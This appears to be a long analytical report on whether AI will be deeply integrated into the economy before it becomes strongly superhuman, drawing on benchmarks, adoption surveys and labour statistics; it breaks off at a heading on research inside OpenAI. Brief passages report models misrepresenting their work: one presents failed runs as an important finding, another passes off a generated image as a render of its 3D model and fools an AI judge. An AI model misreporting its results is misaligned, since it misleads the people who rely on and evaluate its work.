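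In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander makes the same comparison with his own guesses. He starts from AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs. His median is ten years until AI does half of them, and four until it is clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields. He concludes that in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading. If AI's share of those jobs starts at 10%, his medians correspond to the top row of the table, with a share of 21% when AI becomes superhuman.

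Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI does half of knowledge jobs within three years. In that case, AI would be doing about two-thirds of knowledge jobs by the end of a four-year takeoff, and deep integration would probably come before strongly superhuman AI. Which comes first in his forecast also depends on how he defines superhuman AI. His median for AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in one year is ten years, the same as his median for AI doing half of knowledge jobs.

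The starting share also matters a lot. If AI already did 30% of the work when it reached roughly human level, its share by the end of a two-year takeoff would be 40% with the 20-year climb and 71% with the five-year climb. Firms might reach a 30% share with weaker AI good at a few common tasks, such as programming and customer service.

AI companies' revenue suggests a much steeper curve than history does. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing around 4.1-fold annually. While a share is small, the S-shaped curve multiplies it by about e^k each year, so 4.1-fold growth would mean a k of 1.4 and a climb from 10% to 90% in just over three years. A two-year takeoff that began at 10% would then end at about 65%. But the project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. A company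 can also pay for a lot of AI without depending on it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI might help with its own deployment. This would raise k. If the help were available as soon as AI reached human level, it could move the outcome from the top row of the table to the bottom one, but it may come too late.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as productive over that period and the supply of compute doubles every six months, so AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in only three. Gan, an economist, chose these inputs for illustration and did not estimate them. But if capability did rise this steeply at the end, there would be hardly any time left for adoption when AI was most able to help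 with it.

Companies and governments could also deliberately lengthen the takeoff period. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories stop at common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan was replying to that proposal. Suppose they paused for five years at roughly human level while firms kept adopting existing AI. With a ten-year climb in adoption, a two-year takeoff would then last seven years and end with AI doing 71% of the work instead of 21%.

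## Controlled tests: where AI is already superhuman and where it still fails at paid work

The takeoff period has not begun, because in late 2026 AI is not yet roughly human-level. The best models still fail most of the freelance projects that researchers give them. In mathematics, however, AI is solving problems that the best mathematicians could not solve for decades.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent produced almost every one from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that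 lets a computer check every step. Each result took around three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

The model made progress on 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. That is a very high rate for problems nobody had solved, but no employer would keep a bookkeeper who got only 6% of the accounts right. Mathematicians can tolerate so many failures because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A few errors still got through, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

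djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the best year saw four. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem of all, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. One might suspect that AI mostly searches for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count may still flatter AI a little, since companies have good reason to aim their models at famous problems.

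So far this has changed little outside mathematics. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the gain is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. But he expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

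### Choosing experiments in AI research

Better AI research would shorten the takeoff period, while better mathematics might not. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research taste, the design and interpretation of experiments. In each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, then writes and runs the code and reports back. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

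Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget but had no AI help in designing experiments. The main score compares each model with the best expert attempt on each task:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed

where both have to reach the same result. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. One of its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, salary included. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

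The quality of the models' final results has improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found no new components. The human experts produced nothing new by this standard either, so the standard is demanding for 40 hours of work. But the strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

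The tasks were also unusually tidy, with a quick and accurate score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and it is probably larger than it would be in a fair comparison, because the experts could see their scores.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It measures how often models prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. AI may therefore be better than experts at carrying out a research plan but worse at judging which plan is worth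 pursuing.

Even the narrower skill matters a great deal in takeoff models. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that improving taste could keep progress accelerating on its own rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in a laboratory running huge experiments in parallel as it does on one chip.

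### Freelance projects and professional documents

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, including product designs, animated adverts, floor plans and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours on a project and that the projects were worth just over $144,000 in total. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours to do the work. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

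When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, in results from July 2026. An S-shaped curve through those two figures would pass 50% early in 2027. This projection is very rough, because the newer agents also had better tools and a second AI to criticise their drafts. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate is probably higher now.

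The index is weighted heavily towards pictures, sound and 3D models, so it may understate how much AI could do in accounting. It also covers only one-off commissions, so an agent never has to remember a client's earlier complaints.

AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Experienced members of each profession compare an AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2's work was rated as good as or better than the human's on 71% of the tasks. The same model succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

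Much of this gap must come from which tasks each test includes. Most GDPval tasks produce a document, and each comes with the material needed to do it. A lawyer's assistant might write a good brief from a complete file, but on the job they would also have to find out which papers were missing, and GDPval hardly tests that. Neither score is a good estimate of the share of jobs that AI can do.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited *GDPx* to fields where they expect very capable AI to be worth the most, such as chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% in early November. They deliberately picked hard tasks, so the low score is weaker evidence about ordinary work than the Remote Labor Index is.

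### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

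Some of the mistakes were basic. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 crammed far too much into one chart, even though it had been given plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models still fell short of the employee standard. None of the six models met it, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The standard is strict, since managers also send back many drafts written by people.

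### How long a task AI can finish

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on short and long tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model either succeeds or fails at each one.

A model can have a long time horizon and still be unreliable. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of it. Its chance of finishing a one-hour task is then 92%. It would reach 99%, which is closer to what a payroll department needs, only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

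The measure also depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. That is true of programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. So a model with a time horizon of a month might not be able to do a month's work in most jobs.

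METR's more recent tests of individual models also don't aim to cover ordinary jobs. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget, to judge how much it would speed up research at Anthropic.

### Why the profile is so uneven

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The model scored higher on mathematics problems that few people could solve than on the kind of computer use that fills almost every office worker's day.

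Much of the difference probably comes from how easily a computer can check the work, and no program can yet mark freelance projects reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its marks for older models matched those of human judges. It then overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 more than twofold. GPT-5.5 had passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model. Catching the fake required opening the 3D model in the right program, which AI is still bad at, so a developer who used such a judge for training would reward fakes.

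How easily work can be checked does not fully explain where AI does well. Programmers can test code automatically, yet Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the model at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Fable 5.1 ahead of it in software engineering. Companies' choices about what to train for presumably matter too.

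Models also often fail to notice when their work is wrong for its purpose. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into something enjoyable. The research was accurate, but the first version was a dull fifteen-week website with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not spotted any of them itself. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, was more impressed by its plan for a business selling early news of public building projects, though he stopped before finding out whether it could run the business.

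Hardly anyone has properly tested AI on long projects or on coordination with others. No task in TasteVal requires working with other agents in real time, and no project in the Remote Labor Index lasts for months. AI may be worse at coordination and long-term memory than these scores suggest, or those skills may be easier than people expect.

### What unevenness does to the order of events

Skill at mathematics alone does not make AI strongly superhuman, but uneven progress could make the takeoff period very short. Suppose AI becomes an outstanding AI researcher in 2028 and an adequate hotel manager in 2031. By the time it reached roughly human level in most jobs, it would have had three years to improve its own design, and its strongest skills would be far beyond any person's. Its weaker skills might then quickly pass human level too, unless Reed is right that they need experience from outside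 the laboratory. Firms would have little time to adopt AI that was only as good as their employees.

AI's uneven abilities could also help integration come first, if firms hand over a large share of their work, task by task, before the takeoff period starts. Kan and colleagues doubt that adoption will spread so evenly. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable AI pays for itself. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they add that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

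### From a test score to a decision

A simple calculation shows how price and ability interact. Let p be the chance that the AI's work is good enough, V the price of having a person do it, c the cost of an attempt and k the cost of checking the result. Trying the AI first, and hiring a person if it fails, saves money if

pV > c + k

The average project in the Remote Labor Index paid about $600, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each. At its success rate of 15.8%, a client who tried Fable 5 before hiring a person would save an average of $95 in fees per project. If each attempt used the full budget, the client would lose money even if checking the work cost nothing. If checking also cost $60 per attempt, the client would break even at a success rate of 35%. Adoption could therefore stay low while scores climb from 2% to 30%, and rise sharply soon after.

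Real firms have more options than the tests allow. A client who knows that the model is good at floor plans and bad at music can hand over only the floor plans. An employee can also use a draft that meets 65% of the requirements if fixing it is quicker than starting again. The tests don't cover what an undetected mistake would cost, who would be liable for it, or whether the firm would keep anyone who could take the work back.

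Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from its test and partly automated it in daily work. A colleague can see at a glance whether a chart is wrong, and a bad one wastes a few minutes. A hospital would have far more reason to keep a pharmacist checking drug doses set by an equally reliable model.

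## Surveys, payments and economic statistics: how far AI has entered ordinary work

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses used it in the two weeks to 3 May. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports 89%. Benaich (2026) compares the three in *AI adoption in 2026* and notes that a gap between them is not evidence that any is wrong.

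### Who counts as a user

| Source | Who is in the data | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Ramp | US businesses that pay bills through Ramp | Any payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |

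The Census Bureau gives every business the same weight, and most businesses are small. If a town has nine shops with five employees each and a hospital with 500, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of the town's employers use AI, but 92% of its workers work for an employer that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports a smaller gap nationally. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate of use was 50 to 60%.

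Ramp counts a firm as an AI adopter once it pays anything for AI, so one employee's subscription is enough. The count misses free chatbots and any AI the firm doesn't buy through Ramp. In its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), Ramp said that surveys of AI adoption are often unreliable. Payments are harder to misreport, but Ramp sees only its own customers, who are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

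McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies, and 36% work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of the roughly 1,500 who described how AI affected their own work, 72% were executives or senior managers. A company with 80,000 employees counts as a user even if only its marketing department regularly uses AI. Other surveys of executives also find high rates of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI.

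Newer figures suggest that the share of firms using AI is still rising in the Census data but may have levelled off among Ramp's customers. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of American firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Six months earlier, slightly over 20% had expected to. Firms now predict their AI use well, but in 2023 they expected the number of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. In the first months of 2026, between 20 and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, so the rate is probably still in the low twenties. The growth has come from firms with at least 20 employees.

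Among Ramp's customers, AI adoption rose from 50.4% in March to 56% in July, and was 55.9% in September. Two months are too few to establish a plateau, but adoption would have to speed up again to reach the level Epoch AI extrapolated in 2025, about 80% of businesses by 2028. Epoch AI got that figure by fitting an S-shaped curve to Ramp's data after adjusting for the mix of industries.

In Britain, the gap between official and executive surveys is similar. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023. A survey of British executives put the figure at 71%. On 29 October, Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade released *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April and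 later spoke at length with 50 of them. They asked what share of staff used AI, how often, and whether a person checked the results, which is closer to measuring integration than counting users. The case studies include a hotel, a coach company and a charity that runs outdoor play. The interviews ended two months before the ONS survey, so the ONS has the more recent national figures.

Workers often use AI without their employer doing so officially, so counting firms misses people such as an accountant who quietly uses a free chatbot. ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education in May and June, well above the share of businesses that used it. In the United States, 43% of workers said in early 2026 that they used generative AI for their job. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found firms that use AI in some function although no worker uses it for their own tasks.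 Counting workers would miss such a firm, for example a shop with an automatic pricing system and no chatbots.

### How much of the working week involves AI

How widely AI is used is a poor guide to how much work it does. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, estimate that Americans used generative AI for 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. They also ask workers how much time it saves them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) reports that, by this measure, AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. That is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI.

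People may be bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date. But if workers can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, the true figure could easily be 30 or 80 minutes instead of 52.

Workers in many occupations use AI, but few tasks are usually done with it. The Equitable Growth column *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) examines what share of the people who do each task in American jobs use AI for it. That share is at least a fifth for more than 40% of tasks, but at least half for fewer than 3%.

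Firms also describe their use as shallow. Among British adopters with ten or more employees, only 10% told the ONS that they used AI extensively, and 15% said that more than half their staff used it in their daily work. The average adopter used 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The main exception is a small group of heavy spenders. TechInformed reports that the top 1% of adopters in Ramp's data spent a median of $7,401 per employee per month, against $12 for the median adopter. This matters for the revenue-based calculation in the discussion of takeoff models, which implied that AI could go from 10% to 90% of work in just over three years. If a few customers account for most of AI companies' revenue, that revenue can quadruple in a year without the median firm changing much.

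*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) reports that AI spending per employee among the top 1% of spenders fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. August holidays may explain part of the drop. AI companies had also cut prices, and some businesses had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The average price that firms paid per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, had fallen 41% since March, so spending can fall while use goes up.

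### How often people hand over whole tasks

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into augmentation, in which a person and the model work on a task together, and automation, in which the person hands over the task. In 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%.

The trend did not continue. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers one week of February 2026. In that week, according to PPC Land, 53% of conversations on Claude's website and apps were collaborative, up from 52% the previous November. Automation also fell sharply among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, though PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the workflows were classified.

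A count of conversations is a poor measure of autonomy, because a job that runs unattended all night counts the same as a question about punctuation. It also covers only one company's customers, many of whom are programmers. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it knew little about what happened to people's work outside their sessions with Claude, and in April it began surveying users to find out.

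Tinkoff and colleagues asked how widely organisations use agents. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" means going beyond experiments and pilots, but the use can still be narrow, so a bank that uses an agent only to reset passwords could be in the 40%. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function.

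Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes an August 2026 survey, conducted with the polling company Ipsos, that comes closer to measuring whether AI is replacing people. Of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. The survey does not show how much work AI took over or whether anyone checked the results. A manager who had stopped paying a freelancer to proofread one newsletter would answer yes, as would one who had replaced a whole team.

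This result can be reconciled with *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which found that 66% of firms using AI relied on it solely to augment workers' tasks. A lawyer who uses AI for research she used to send to a junior colleague probably thinks of it as helping with her own job, though to the colleague it has taken over part of his. Firms surveyed about whether AI augments or replaces their workers will therefore tend not to report this kind of replacement, especially if nobody loses a job straight away.

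### What firms say is holding them back

Firms rarely cite regulation or staff resistance as barriers to using AI, although both are prominent in arguments that adoption will be slow. In earlier ONS research, the barriers British firms mentioned most often were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, 41% of businesses with ten or more employees reported no barriers. A lack of expertise had delayed about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees, and cost had affected 7 to 14% of firms, depending on their size.

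This is weak evidence that regulation will stay unimportant. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters faces hardly any rules. It would face many more if it let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor, and few hospitals have got far enough to try.

"Difficulty finding a use" could support either Patel, who thinks the models lack essential abilities, or Amodei, who thinks organisations cause part of the delay. A builder's merchant would give a survey the same answer whether nobody there had spent an afternoon looking for a use or someone had spent a month looking and the models kept losing track of the stock.

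Cost seems to matter more as organisations use AI more heavily. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. "High performers", the 6% who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and describe its value as significant, reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents.

### Productivity and output

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown by 2.1% over the past year, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. That does not rule out a contribution from AI. Suppose workers are right about the time they save, and spend all of it on equally productive work. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the hours saved rose from 1.62% to 2.16% of the total, which would have raised output per hour by

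(1 − 0.0162) / (1 − 0.0216) − 1 ≈ 0.55%

An extra half a percentage point of productivity growth every year would be important, but growth often varies by more than that for other reasons. Workers presumably also spend some of the time they save on longer breaks.

Total output looks stronger, and Axios reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that business investment in AI contributed to the growth. But most of this investment goes into building AI rather than using it. Epoch AI estimates that the AI boom has doubled the share of American output spent on data centres, computing hardware and networks, from 0.7% to 1.4% in early 2026. Spending could rise this fast without much change in how offices work.

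Inside firms, the benefits to individuals are easier to find than the benefits to the business. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings. The share reporting higher earnings has hardly changed in a year, even though the share of organisations scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years.

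### Jobs

American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Firms were hiring very little, but AI was not causing large numbers of layoffs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is around 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend.

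AI's effect on jobs may show up in reduced hiring rather than in layoffs. In a November 2026 report, which Axios summarises in *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people firms never hired, and the report cites AI as a possible cause.

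The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for all of it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not reliably do most office work. Interest rates had risen steeply, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their old pace. AI could still have deepened a slump that began for other reasons, but the totals alone cannot show how much.

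Two research teams have tried to isolate the effect of AI using much more detailed records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Encouragement greatly increased use, which helped them distinguish the effect of chatbots from that of ambition, which might lead people both to earn more and to try new tools.

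The study found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and it could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but little of that gain led to higher pay. The study is strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about agents in late 2026, which can finish a programming task that would take a person a day.

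*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. It compares jobs in which AI could do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with jobs in which it could do little, such as nursing assistance. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the first group relative to the second. Employment of older workers in the first group held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate work, and barely appeared where they used it to assist them.

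A general downturn in technology could produce a similar pattern, since technology firms employ many young programmers. But the decline remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm, so that a company's bad year would affect both groups, and when they left out technology companies. Their explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. However, a firm that needs to save money may cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI, and comparing workers within a firm does not rule that out.

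The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who already had jobs, so they would have missed graduates whom nobody hired. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, the earnings and hours of current staff could stay the same for years while the number of new jobs shrank. The Burning Glass finding fits this explanation too. American firms may also have reacted differently from Danish ones, or AI may have had little to do with the American decline.

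Firms report only small effects on employment so far. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2% of American firms reported that AI had reduced employment. In Britain, 6% of firms that used AI to improve their operations reported a smaller workforce and 1% a larger one. Among McKinsey's respondents at organisations that use AI, 14% reported a decline in their workforce in 2026, though 32% had predicted one a year before. This year 39% predict one.

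In the American figures, job losses were more common in firms that had put AI into many functions and invested in changing their operations. Once the researchers accounted for those changes, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with job losses. This is a correlation, and firms that were planning to cut staff may have invested in AI for that reason. But it suggests that a company could give everyone a chatbot without needing fewer people, and that its workforce would shrink only when it reorganized work around AI.

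### Why the effects are still small

The simplest explanation is that people do not use AI very much. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours, it could have raised output per hour by about 2.2% in total over the more than three years since it appeared. A Danish accountant who saves 3% of her time will probably not get a raise for it. Such shallow use would produce almost exactly the results seen in earnings records, productivity statistics and executives' reports.

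A second explanation is that firms have invested in adoption but have yet to see the benefits, as in the productivity J-curve. McKinsey's high performers offer some support for this. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Similarly, the gains from electric motors came mostly to factories that changed their layout. But only 92 respondents were high performers, and McKinsey selected them by their results. A well-run company might redesign its workflows, earn more and credit AI with too much of the increase.

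Delayed gains would also have to be large to count as deep integration. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. These changes seem too small to be signs that deep integration is near, although executives could easily fail to foresee what much better models would let them do.

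The effects may instead be large but missing from the statistics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so little of this value appears in measured output. Epoch AI calculates that official figures have also understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit much of the income that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, generates in the United States. The gap could reach two points by 2028.

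Both errors are real, but they explain little about how far AI has entered ordinary work. The $172 billion is a little over half a percent of American output, and it includes personal uses such as planning holidays. Nvidia's missing income comes from supplying chips, not from an insurer using them to settle claims. Errors in the national accounts also cannot explain why executives see so little change in their own companies, where they can count staff and sales. Shallow use of AI is probably the main reason, with delay also contributing in the minority of firms that have begun to reorganise.

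### The economy on the four dimensions

| Dimension | Recent reading | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Just over 21% of US firms | Up about 3 percentage points in roughly half a year |
| Intensity | AI saves 2.2% of US working hours | Up about half a point in a year |
| Autonomy | 40% of large and 22% of smaller organisations scaling agents | Up 13 points in a year at large organisations, flat at smaller ones |
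| Dependence | No direct measure | Unknown |

The intensity figures allow a rough check on the S-shaped curves used earlier to compare adoption with takeoff. The share of working hours saved by AI grew over the past year at a pace that implies a k of about 0.29. If it kept following such a curve, it would take 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and would reach 50% around 2039. The share of hours in which people use generative AI grew faster, with a k of about 0.46, so the same rise would take between nine and ten years. Both would take far longer than the three years implied by revenue.

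On the slower curve, AI would be saving only about 7% of working hours at the start of 2030. If roughly human-level AI arrived then, the takeoff period would begin with adoption below the 10% assumed earlier, and deep integration before strongly superhuman AI would be even less likely.

Each of these projections rests on two surveys, and the savings series dipped slightly in mid-2025, so the true trend could be noticeably faster or slower. The projections will also miss more of AI's effect as it takes over whole jobs, because Bick and colleagues survey people who have jobs. A clerk can report the time an agent saves her when it does part of her work, but if it takes over all of her work and she leaves, nobody remains to report it. The surveys would then show intensity levelling off just as AI began doing whole jobs.

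Agents could make that happen. Large organisations have been adopting them quickly, but smaller ones, which employ a great many people, have not. If this continues, some big companies could hand most of their office work to agents years before the typical business does.

Dependence on AI is much harder to measure. Judging by the time-saving figures, if every chatbot stopped working tomorrow, American workers would need about 52 more minutes a week to get the same work done, which would be irritating but manageable. That estimate leaves out systems that run unattended, such as software that reorders stock overnight, and statistical agencies do not ask how long a firm could operate without them.

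Two of the findings suggest that dependence on AI may be growing unnoticed. About a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Software built this way would keep running if the agents disappeared, but the organisation might have no one who could repair it. And if firms are hiring fewer 23-year-olds to do work that AI can do, they will have fewer experienced 33-year-olds a decade later. By then a firm might be unable to take the work back from AI, even if it had never dismissed anyone.

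## Case reports: AI laboratories, software, government and armed forces

A few organisations use AI for far more of their work than the national average. At the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, or about $50,000 a month, compared with $12 per employee at the median AI adopter in Ramp's data. These organisations may affect the order of events more than thousands of average firms do, if the AI Futures Project is right that only laboratories, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI early.

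### Research inside OpenAI

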